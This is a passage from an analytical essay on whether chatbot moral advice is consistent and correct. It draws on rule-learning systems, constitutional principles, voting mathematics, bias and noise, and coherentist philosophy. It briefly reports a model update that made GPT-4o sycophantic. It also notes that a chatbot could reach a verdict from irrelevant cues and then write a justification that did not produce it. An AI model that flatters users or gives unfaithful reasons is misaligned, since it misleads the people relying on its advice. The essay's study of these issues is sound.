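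Consistency training can also spread mistakes, because it copies the answer to the plain question whether or not that answer is good. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by using only harmful requests that the model already refused when users asked directly.

### Learning a rule from cases

Neither remedy ensures that an advisor's verdicts on different cases fit together. One way to ensure this is to derive a single rule from cases that experts have judged and make the advisor follow it. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, did this with a prototype called MedEthEx. It deals with only one dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind.

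An ethicist scores each option from −2 (seriously violated) to +2 (fully satisfied) on three duties: to prevent harm, to improve the patient's life and to respect the patient's autonomy. In one case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. Trying again to change his mind scores +1, +1 and −1, while accepting his refusal scores −1, −1 and +1. Subtracting the second set from the first gives +2, +2 and −2. The table shows these differences for all four cases used in training.

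| The patient refuses… | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
| medicine to ease a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
| chemotherapy, because he denies having cancer | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
| simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently because of depression | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

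The program looks for the loosest rule that fits every verdict. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Start with a rule that always recommends trying again. This is wrong for the antibiotic and the virus.
2. Require an autonomy difference of at least −2. This excludes the antibiotic case, where the decision is fully the patient's own.
3. Require a harm difference of at least +1. This excludes the virus case, but also the growth, where the doctor should try again.
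4. Add an alternative condition to bring the growth back in: a benefit difference of at least +3.

The finished rule is:

try again if autonomy ≥ −2 and (harm ≥ 1 or benefit ≥ 3); otherwise accept

Under this rule, the health worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if it will lead to any preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in their life. The rule covers all 18 combinations of scores that can arise in this dilemma. For example, if a patient's terror of needles leads her to refuse an injection that would prevent some harm but bring no other benefit, the differences are +2, 0 and −2, and the health worker should challenge her decision.

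A simple points system could not have produced these verdicts. Suppose harm, benefit and autonomy had fixed positive weights h, b and a. Accepting the refusal of the antibiotic requires 3a > 4h + 4b, so a must be greater than h + b. Trying again with the cancer patient requires 2h + 2b > 2a, so a must also be less than h + b, which is impossible.

For a given set of scores, MedEthEx has all four kinds of consistency. It always applies the same rule, its input doesn't include the wording of the case, and its advice changes when the duties at stake change enough. But people still have to supply the scores, and they can score inconsistently. If one nurse thinks the religious patient's decision is fully autonomous, the advice is to accept it. If another suspects pressure from his family and scores his autonomy one point lower, the difference becomes −2 and the advice is to try again. A language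 model could do the scoring, but its scores might depend on how the nurse described the case.

A successor, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson 2014), can learn rules for other dilemmas and add new relevant features. If an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist must either revise a verdict or identify a difference between the cases. Suppose the ethicist says that an automated car should take over from one speeding driver but not from another. The ethicist might explain that the second driver is rushing a passenger to hospital, and the program would then add the prevention of imminent harm to its list of features. This closely resembles the case-to-case reasoning that Campbell and Kumar described, except that the program records the answer. It can also trace each part of its rule to the cases behind it, so a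 user could ask what the rule is based on.

Five ethicists answered 28 questions to test the program's rules, and their answers matched its verdicts 123 times out of 140. That figure is a little inflated, because 60% of the questions came from the training cases and one of the ethicists had worked on the project. The other four agreed with the program 85% of the time, and the dilemma about refusing treatment caused the most disagreement. Learning a rule this way also takes a lot of expert effort for each kind of dilemma, and nobody has done it for the whole range of questions people ask chatbots.

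### Why written principles are not enough

Developers of general chatbots more often write their principles in ordinary language. In a method called constitutional AI, a model uses a written list of principles to criticise and compare answers, and the developer uses those judgments in training. Although the list resembles a set of shared criteria, its wording can be read in more than one way. For example, the principle "keep promises unless it would cause serious hardship" leaves unclear whether losing the deposit on a holiday counts as serious hardship.

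He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much room such principles leave for interpretation. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, and asked five open models whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree in more than half of the conversations, and for the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to agree in over 85%. These figures measure disagreement between models, not how often a single model switches readings. But if several readings are plausible, a single model can adopt a narrow one for Ruth and a broad one for Clara.

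Lawyers have long dealt with this problem, and He and colleagues borrowed two of their solutions. One was to tell the models how to interpret the rules, for example narrowly, by their text alone, or broadly, by their purpose. This generally reduced disagreement, though more for some rules than for others. The other was to rewrite the rules. A program proposed new wordings and kept those that produced the most similar verdicts across 12 ways of reading a rule. The researchers then tested the rewritten rules on 5,000 new conversations, using entropy to measure how far the readings disagreed.

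| Original rule: the response must… | Entropy | Rewritten rule: the response must… | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty (abridged) | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |

The second rewriting shows where some of the disagreement came from. A soup recipe doesn't promote torture, but it doesn't oppose it either, so a strict reader would say it breaks the original rule. The new version removes this problem by replacing a duty to speak out with a duty not to approve. Most of the seven people who checked the selected rewrites saw no substantial change of meaning, yet a chatbot that said nothing when a user praised slavery would break the old rule and arguably follow the new one. He and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting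 can change a rule's meaning, and that agreement among readers does not guarantee they have understood what its author intended.

Clearer rules therefore help with principled consistency, but only if they still express the criteria people wanted. They also do not settle conflicts between rules. Even if "be honest" and "be kind" were each perfectly clear, an advisor could put honesty first on Monday and kindness first on Tuesday.

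### Keeping past rulings

Courts limit this freedom by following precedent. An advisor could do something similar by storing its verdicts, with the facts and reasons, and looking up similar cases before answering a new question. Once it had ruled that honesty came before kindness in one case, it would need a relevant difference to rule otherwise in a similar one. This would make its advice more repeatable, even when the developer replaced the underlying model, and encourage principled consistency. It would secure invariance only if the advisor could recognise an old case when it was reworded.

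*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares language models to judges and their training data to precedent. The comparison is useful but loose. A judge can look up an earlier decision and argue about whether it applies, whereas a model normally has no record of what it told other users. Precedent also binds judges even when they think the earlier decision was wrong. This could be a serious problem for an advisor that samples its answers. If its first ruling on late repayments was one it would give only 30% of the time, following precedent would bias its later rulings toward that answer.

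Courts can overrule their own precedents. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion in the United States, the majority called following precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command." The dissenting judges accused them of abandoning a principle central to the rule of law. The two sides disagreed about when a court may overrule itself, but everyone could see that the Court had done so and read its reasons. When an update changes a chatbot's advice, users may not be told that it changed or why.

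Suppose a chatbot told Clara in March that she owed no apology, and tells her in May that she does. There are several possible explanations:

- Clara has since mentioned the holiday, so the facts are different.
- The developer found that the model had been overlooking broken promises whenever the borrower eventually paid. The new answer corrects a mistake in applying the old criteria.
- The developer decided that promises between relatives should count for more. This is a correction only if the new criteria are better.
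- An update meant to improve the model's writing happened to change its verdict. This is a lapse, even if the May answer is right, because nothing about Clara's case or the criteria explains the change.

A correction should also apply to everyone. If the chatbot now tells Clara to apologise but still tells Omar that he need not, its developer has not corrected a principle. Advice can change without anyone deciding to change the principles behind it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic, an episode noted in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models. People who asked about a quarrel that week may have got more flattering advice than they would have a month earlier.

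Old training material can cause the opposite problem. If a developer revises its guidelines but still trains on answers written under the previous ones, the model keeps learning the old policy, which Irpan and colleagues call "specification staleness". Consistency training reduces this risk because it generates fresh answers from the current model each time.

Developers should notify users of these changes, because users may have acted on the old advice or be about to. At a minimum, developers should date each version, say when they have changed its criteria, and publish a fixed set of sample cases showing which verdicts have changed. A careful user could then check whether an answer from March still stands, though most people would never do so.

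People who received advice that the developer now considers seriously wrong have a stronger claim to be told. A solicitor who discovers a harmful mistake in their advice should tell the client, as well as avoid repeating it with the next one. To do the same for chatbot users, the developer would have to store and search records of their private quarrels, which many would reasonably dislike. A compromise is to attach the notice to the saved conversation, so that Clara sees it if she reopens the chat. The notice would not reach her if she had deleted the conversation, and it would be of little use if she and Ruth had already stopped speaking.

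## Consistency without correctness

A chatbot could meet every demand for consistency and still give bad advice. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put the trolley problem to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and most of its other responses gave no clear answer. o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, answered yes 99.2% of the time and never answered no. Its answers were far more repeatable, but the data don't show that they were right, since they would have been just as repeatable if it had answered no 992 times.

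GPT-4o was the steadier model on the footbridge case. It answered no 89% of the time and never answered yes, while o1-mini answered yes 40.1% of the time, answered no 19.4% of the time and refused to answer in a third of cases. So a person who always followed the steadier model would follow o1-mini on the lever case and GPT-4o on the footbridge case.

Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was becoming more utilitarian, though they acknowledged that they had not varied their prompts. Himmelreich (2026) varied the prompts in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so he tested GPT-4o and three other models, asking each model each version of the question 100 times. One version described the dilemma instead of just naming it, and another asked whether the act was "morally permissible". The table shows how often each model answered yes.

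| Model | Trolley: original | Trolley: described | Trolley: "permissible" | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5% | 43% | 9% |

GPT-4o had seemed undecided about the trolley mainly because it refused or evaded the original question. Himmelreich attributes this to the words "Should I", which he thinks trigger safety refusals. But describing the case also raised the yes rate to 100%, apparently with those words still in the question. He concludes that reasoning makes these models more decisive about the trolley, not more utilitarian, and that all four are utilitarian about it by default. The claim about a default goes too far, since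 most people who are not utilitarians would pull the lever too, and GPT-4o never agreed to push the stranger.

The "permissible" version also changes the type of advice requested. GPT-4o-mini usually said that pushing the stranger was permissible but that the user should not do it. These answers are compatible because many permissible acts are not duties.

GPT-4o-mini's perfect score on the trolley problem is less impressive than it looks. When Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", it still answered "yes", so its advice reversed. GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers to the original trolley question fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, although the model version was the same and the rate was stable within each session. Repeating a question 1,000 times in one afternoon therefore doesn't show how steady a model's answers are over longer periods.

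### What a contradiction proves

For any advisor that answers yes-or-no questions, there could be a second that always gives the opposite answer. The two would be equally repeatable and invariant, but the second would be wrong wherever the first is right. Comparing an advisor's answers only with each other therefore cannot show which of the two it is.

An advisor can be right most of the time without being consistent. Asked the same question repeatedly, it might give the right answer nine times out of ten and a wrong one the tenth. An advisor that is always right must be consistent if each question has a single right answer, which is why a contradiction is evidence of error.

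The amount of error can be estimated. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an advisor gives one of them with probability p. Two separate runs agree if both give that answer or both give the other, so the probability of agreement is:

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Someone who has measured a can solve for p:

p = (1 ± √(2a − 1)) / 2

If a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and two runs of an advisor agree with probability a, the advisor's accuracy on that question is at most (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2, but it can be far lower. For example, if two runs agree 82% of the time, the advisor gives one answer 90% of the time and the other 10%, so it is right either 90% or 10% of the time. GPT-4o's clear answers to Pfeffer and colleagues' trolley question split 57% to 43%, so at most 57% of them were right. o1-mini's clear answers were all the same, so they were either all right or all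 wrong.

The same ceiling applies to average accuracy over many questions, but an advisor can reach it only if it is equally inconsistent on all of them. An advisor that gave the same answer every time on 64% of questions and tossed a coin on the rest would also agree with itself 82% of the time on average, but it could be right at most 82% of the time.

A similar rule applies to reworded questions. If a share f of pairs of equivalent questions get contradictory answers, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least f/2 of all the answers are wrong. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the point of view of Reddit posts, 24.3% of verdicts flipped, which implies that at least 12% of the answers were wrong. Answers that agreed could also be wrong, so with only two possible verdicts the true figure could be anything from 12% to 88%.

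These calculations assume that each question has one right answer. If the hospice and the food bank are equally good, an advisor that suggests them on alternate days makes no mistake. The rule for pairs also assumes that the change in wording is irrelevant. If retelling a post in the third person removes signs that the narrator is sorry, both verdicts could be right.

### Why voting helps only some advisors

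One remedy for an unsteady advisor is to ask it the same question several times in separate conversations and follow the majority. If the chance of a right answer is p each time, the chance that a majority of nine is right is:

P = Σ (from k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the nine answers are right. The table applies the formula to three advisors on yes–no questions.

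| Advisor | Single answer right | Two answers agree | Majority of nine right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% likely to be right on every question | 90% | 82% | 99.9% |
| Never varies, and is right on 70% of questions | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| 40% likely to be right on every question | 40% | 52% | 27% |

A buyer who tested only repeatability would choose the second advisor, which is wrong three times as often as the first. Voting nearly eliminates the first advisor's errors but doesn't help the second, which makes the same mistakes every time. Voting makes the third advisor worse, because its most likely answer is wrong.

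When a question has more than two possible answers, voting can pick the right one even if the model gives it less than half the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if a model is right 30% of the time, the right answer can still win the vote as long as the wrong answers are scattered. On a set of school maths problems, voting over 40 answers raised one model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. A yes–no moral question, however, has only one wrong answer, so if the model gives it more than half the time, it will tend to win the vote.

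A higher average can also hide losses on many questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) asked two small models 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered its accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. The average still rose because most of the losses were small and accuracy improved greatly on a few questions. These are weak models on hard questions, and a stronger model would presumably lose accuracy on fewer. But someone with a moral question usually can't tell whether the model's most likely answer to it is wrong.

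Making a model repeatable by always taking its most likely verdict has much the same effect as taking a majority vote over unlimited runs. A model that would give the right verdict on a case 90% of the time will then always give it, but a model that would give the wrong verdict 60% of the time will always be wrong.

### Bias and noise

Statisticians describe the difference between these advisors as one of noise and bias. Noise is unwanted scatter among answers to one question, while bias is error in a constant direction. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate it with teams at a shooting range. One team's shots cluster on the bullseye, another's cluster off to one side, and a third's scatter widely. Someone who sees only the backs of the targets can tell which team is scattered, but not which of the two tight clusters is on the bullseye. In an interview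 with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman gives the formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose Clara asks how much she should add to her repayment to make up for the delay, and £30 is right by her criteria. One advisor answers £20, £30 or £40 equally often. It has no bias, but its noise gives it a mean squared error of (100 + 0 + 100) / 3, or about 67. An advisor that always answers £35 has a mean squared error of 25, all from bias, so it is better even though it is never exactly right. An advisor that always answers £45 has a mean squared error of 225. Repeating the question would reveal that the first advisor's answers vary, but not that the second advisor is more accurate than the third.

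The formula also works for yes–no advice if a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An advisor that is right with probability p has a bias of 1 − p in size, and its noise squared is p(1 − p). Together they give:

(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

This is the error rate. For the advisor that is right 90% of the time on every question, noise contributes 0.09 and bias 0.01. For the advisor that never varies and is right on 70% of questions, the whole error rate of 0.30 is bias. Since the noise term also equals (1 − a) / 2, repeating questions is enough to measure it. Measuring bias is harder because it requires knowing the right answers.

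Kahneman suspects that noise often causes more error than bias does, and that people neglect it because they can see bias in a single decision but noise only in statistics. He is mainly interested in differences between people who do the same job, such as judges or insurance underwriters. Making a chatbot repeatable removes nearly all the noise in its answers to identical questions, so almost all the error left in those answers is bias. Kahneman counts variation as noise only if it is unwanted. Film reviewers don't need to agree, and someone who asks a chatbot for several ways to see a quarrel may want variety too.

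### When agreement is a good sign

Researchers can check how often consistent answers are right when the questions have an answer key. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, many of them from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, for example by paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, and scored how much the answers agreed.

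In their results, consistent answers were wrong 5.8% of the time and inconsistent ones 33.7%, so consistency was evidence of correctness. But 60% of all wrong answers were consistent, because the models answered about nine questions in ten consistently. In most of these errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Asking a second model helped less than it would have if the two models' mistakes were independent, because they shared 159 consistent errors rather than the expected 45 or so.

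Consistency is a weaker sign of correctness when the questions are harder for the model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested GPT-4.1, the most consistent of the four models that judged the Reddit quarrels, on graduate-level science questions. It often gave the same answer to a question in at least 80% of its attempts, but that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini repeated its answers less often and was about as accurate. Newer models know more science, but they may also repeat their mistakes more consistently. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off and found that two wrong answers to a question were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

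The value of a consistent answer therefore depends on how often the model is right about that kind of question. For finance exams, a tester can check this against an answer key. People disagree about which moral answers are correct, so a tester cannot assume that the finance figures apply to moral questions.

### The coherent villain

Philosophers have long disputed whether coherence can show that beliefs are true. Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has all the facts, reasons without error and never changes his mind. An advisor built on his criteria could have all four kinds of consistency. It would recommend cruelty however the user worded the question, would change its advice when another act would cause more pain, and could cite one principle behind every verdict.

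Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Critics reply that for any coherent system of beliefs, there could be equally coherent systems that contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls this the alternative systems objection. It also describes the isolation objection, that it is unclear how anyone could learn about the world outside their beliefs merely from the fact that those beliefs fit together.

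Some coherentists compare beliefs to witnesses whose agreement can settle a case even if none of them would be convincing alone. The comparison works only if the witnesses are independent and have some credibility to begin with. If two independent witnesses are each right 70% of the time about a yes–no question, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 84% of the time (0.49 / 0.58). If each is right only half the time, agreement doesn't make them more likely to be right, and if each is right 40% of the time, agreement lowers their chance of being right to 31%.

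The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* distinguishes coherentism proper from the more modest view that coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have other support. Incoherence can still count against a set of beliefs, much as a contradiction counts against an advisor.

### Searching a model for the truth

AI researchers met a practical version of the alternative systems objection when they tried to find out what a model knows without telling it any answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. They took pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", recorded the model's internal activity for each, and trained a simple program called a probe to turn that activity into a probability of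 truth. For each pair, training minimized:

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for giving both statements a probability of 50%. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly. It also halved their sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

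In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that properties other than truth also pass this test. Let h be 1 if a question has some yes–no property, such as mentioning an animal, and 0 if it doesn't. If the probe sets p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h, the two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so both terms are zero. Every such property gets a perfect score, and so does its opposite. Burns and colleagues could not tell from their probe alone which of its two answers meant "true", so they used labelled examples to decide.

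Farquhar and colleagues then showed that this happens in practice. They prompted a model to say whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and many probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompts said what someone called Alice thought of each review, the probes tracked her opinion instead. The method found whatever feature was most prominent in the model's activity, and the consistency condition did not ensure that this feature was truth.

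Later methods did better by imposing stricter requirements. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) searched for a set of true or false labels that were logically consistent and that the model could predict from one another. Training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct ones for checking maths solutions and spotting common misconceptions. But when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects good poetry with mentioning the sun. The researchers also asked five people to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. These people's labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

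A theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), helps explain the successes. The search for coherence starts from a model that already favours some coherent sets of answers over others, because it was trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The search goes wrong when the strongest pattern is not the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether political statements were factually correct. Most of the methods they tried sorted the statements by political leaning instead. In a separate test on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the methods were about as confident about contested political values as about maths.

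Making a moral advisor coherent may not make it reliable, because the strongest pattern in what people have written about apologies might reflect what is polite, or what people approve of in public, rather than what is right.

### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers rely on coherence too. Reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls made famous, involves adjusting principles and judgments in light of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Clara might begin by thinking that people should apologise for breaking promises, but that she owes Ruth no apology for breaking hers. She has to give up one of these beliefs or find an exception she can defend, and then check the result against other cases and arguments. She reaches equilibrium when nothing needs further revision.

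Critics of reflective equilibrium say that if a person starts with bad moral judgments, the method will produce bad ones. Caligula could follow it too, and end up with a more coherent account of why suffering is good. *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium* (Ellis and McBrayer, 2019) calls this the Garbage-In, Garbage-Out Objection. The paper defends the method on the grounds that if something seems true to a person, that gives them some reason to believe it, so their initial judgments have some credibility. But cruelty seems good to Caligula, so this defence may give him some reason to believe that it is.

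Rawls offered a different safeguard by starting only from considered judgments, which exclude those people make when they are upset, frightened or likely to gain from the answer. Other defenders treat moral intuitions as evidence in their own right and say that coherence only helps to sort it. Many also claim less for the method than its critics suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that advocates have offered it as an account of justification rather than truth. A person in reflective equilibrium may be justified in holding a false moral view.

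These defences give little support to a chatbot whose developers have trained it to agree with itself. They apply to a person who began with careful judgments and revised them for reasons, and consistency training can produce a similar result without either. The method can still work if Clara uses the chatbot's answers to test her own judgments, but then it justifies her conclusions rather than the chatbot's record.

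### What it means for advice to be correct

Moral realists believe that some moral statements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, Clara either owes Ruth an apology or does not, and a perfectly consistent advisor can be wrong about it. The ceiling on accuracy and the minimum error rate apply directly, except in cases such as ties. A realist also has the hardest time measuring bias, because no survey or panel of experts determines what is right.

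For relativists, opposite answers could both be correct if Clara and Ruth belong to societies with different norms about family debts. If they share a society, one of the answers must still be wrong. An advisor can also be consistently wrong by a relativist's standard, for instance if it applies Californian norms to everybody. A relativist can measure some of the advisor's bias by studying each society's norms, though members of a society may disagree about them.

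For constructivists, a moral claim is correct if it would result from the right kind of reasoning or agreement. T. M. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if any set of principles that allowed it would be one somebody could reasonably reject. Consistency can matter more on this view, though constructivists disagree about how much. Christine Korsgaard argued that anyone who values anything at all is committed to valuing humanity in everyone, so Caligula must have made a mistake. Sharon Street thinks people's reasons depend on what follows from their own values, and she accepts that a truly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people.

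Street's view comes closest to treating coherence as correctness, but even on her view, a chatbot's high score on a consistency test would not show that its advice is correct, because the advice must follow from the values of the person who has to act. A chatbot could be coherent in its own terms and still be wrong about what follows from Clara's values.

Removing an inconsistency therefore requires a moral choice. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue that correcting a bias presupposes a view of the right answer, and that removing such biases does not make a model neutral. If a chatbot would refuse both to order the killing of an injured deer and to prevent it, a developer can make its answers consistent by having both favor the deer's death or both favor its survival. The two changes would improve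 the chatbot's consistency score equally.

### Reasonableness instead of ground truth

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 studies of moral competence in language models. They found that 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the opinions of experts or paid volunteers, while 28 measured consistency. They think this puts too much emphasis on reference standards, because reasonable people disagree on most complicated moral questions. That disagreement may be a reason for testers to stop using such standards.

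A majority vote among those people does not solve the problem. Suppose Clara owes an apology if and only if her promise was binding and she had no good excuse for breaking it. Three people consider her case.

| | Was the promise binding? | Did she lack a good excuse? | Does she owe an apology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
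| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a general form of this result, and Snoswell and colleagues cite such results as a reason not to treat aggregated opinion as the truth. Voting over a chatbot's own answers carries the same risk, because taking the majority on each question separately can make the advice more repeatable without basing it on a single set of criteria.

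Snoswell and colleagues propose judging a model by whether it is reasonable, as people in a diverse society expect each other to be, rather than against ground truth. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar situations consistently, and makes only reasonable mistakes. Other people can predict such an agent and cooperate with it even if they disagree with its views.

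The proposal rules out the worst advisors. Caligula's advisor is consistent, but its verdicts fall outside any acceptable range. So does the advice to leave a child to drown, which disqualifies the advisor that always says "do nothing". But in both cases it is the acceptable range that excludes the advisor, and somebody has to decide where that range ends. Snoswell and colleagues grant that there may be ground truth in extreme cases. Their proposal therefore replaces a single right answer with a set of permitted ones, which is easier to agree on but still a moral standard.

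Bias within the acceptable range is harder to catch. An advisor might side with the lender in every close dispute over money. A reasonable person could reach each verdict, and the advisor can give decent reasons for it. The advisor also treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are small. It could pass all four tests and still be unfair to borrowers.

The requirement to give reasons might expose such an advisor if its stated reasons were the real ones. However, none of the 69 studies checked whether a model's stated reasons produced its verdict. A chatbot could base its verdict on how the user greeted it and then write a respectable argument for that verdict.

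Reasonable disagreement also doesn't prove that there is no right answer. Geologists disagreed reasonably for decades about whether the continents move, and one side was right. Snoswell and colleagues need only the weaker claim that testers cannot find the right answer, which is plausible for euthanasia but less so for many everyday quarrels. The charge against an inconsistent advisor is also weaker if "apologise" and "no need to apologise" are both acceptable, because an advisor that tells Ruth one and Clara the other may have given both sisters an acceptable answer. It is still at fault because neither sister could have predicted what it would say, and because it treated the same conduct differently depending on who asked.

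When the user has supplied the criteria, testers can use them to mark a chatbot's answer right or wrong, whatever they think about moral truth. If Clara's rule is to keep promises unless doing so would cause serious hardship, and she says that repaying Ruth in June would only have meant a cheaper holiday, even people who reject her rule can work out what it implies.

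## One advisor for many people: fairness and shared error

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by 2026. At that scale, two chatbots with the same accuracy can affect people very differently. Suppose each is right about 90% of quarrels. The first errs at random, so anyone who asks has a 10% chance of getting bad advice. The second always gives the same answer to the same quarrel, so it gives bad advice to everyone whose quarrel is among the 10% it gets wrong. Some people would call the first chatbot unfair, while others would worry more about the second because the same people suffer from its mistakes every time.

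### Whether like cases deserve like advice

Suppose a chatbot tells Omar to apologise to his sister and tells Clara that she need not, although nothing relevant distinguishes their late repayments. The argument that this is unfair runs:

1. People ought to treat like cases alike.
2. Giving someone moral advice is a way of treating them.
3. So an advisor ought to give like advice in like cases.
4. Clara's and Omar's cases are alike, and the advice was not.
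5. So the advisor has wronged at least one of them.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart regarded the first premise as central to justice but incomplete by itself. *Hart on the role of justice in the concept of law* (2022) finds two elements in his account: the precept to treat like cases alike and different cases differently, and the legal criteria that determine which cases are alike. A judge who applies a law impartially to everyone it covers does formal justice, even if the law is bad. By this standard, an advisor that sided with the lender in every quarrel would be formally just.

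Peter Westen, a law professor, argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the maxim adds nothing. Applying it requires a standard for deciding which differences are relevant, but once there is such a standard, nobody needs the maxim. If people who break promises to relatives owe them an apology, then Clara and Omar each owe one, and there is no need to compare them. Westen concluded that equality "should be banished from moral and legal discourse" (quoted in Burton's *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*). On this view, the chatbot's only fault is that it got Clara's case wrong, and Omar's case just made the mistake easier to notice.

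*Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?* replies that Westen's thesis is absolute, so a single counterexample would defeat it. The best place to look is where the standard leaves a choice. Suppose the law allows sentences of two to four years for burglary, and a judge gives Smith two years and Jones four for identical burglaries. Both sentences are lawful, but Jones can still object. Westen could answer that Jones has a right against arbitrary sentences, but it is hard to explain why Jones's sentence was arbitrary without mentioning Smith.

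Christopher Peters agrees with Westen that the usual maxim is a tautology, because it means only that people entitled to equal treatment are entitled to equal treatment. But he identifies a substantive version, in which the fact that one person received a certain treatment is itself a reason to give it to another. This would explain Jones's objection, but it has the awkward consequence that if the chatbot has wrongly told Clara she need not apologise, it has a reason to tell Omar the same.

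### Who has a complaint

The second premise is true in a sense, but advice is not like a prison sentence. Suppose Clara and Omar both owe apologies and the chatbot tells only Omar to apologize. He may resent that Clara got off lightly, but his advice was good, and he owes his sister an apology whatever the chatbot told anyone else. Clara can complain that her advice was bad, but her complaint would be just as strong if Omar had never asked. Ruth may have the best complaint, since she goes without an apology, and hers doesn't depend on Omar either.

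Comparing the advice people receive matters more when they are rivals. If two heirs ask how hard to press their claims to a house, and the chatbot tells one to hold out and the other to give way, the difference itself causes the harm. Comparisons also matter when the advice differs for an objectionable reason. A chatbot that told women to apologise more often than men in the same position would be insulting to women, even if none of the apologies harmed them.

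For this reason, a failure of repeatability seems less unfair than a failure of invariance. If a chatbot errs purely by chance, everyone who asks has the same 90% chance of good advice. Clara was unlucky, like a patient whose doctor was as careful with her as with everyone else but still misdiagnosed her. But chatbots' verdicts also depend on how people tell their stories, and people differ systematically in how they do this. If a chatbot gave worse advice to people writing in a second language, they would have a lower chance of good advice from the start.

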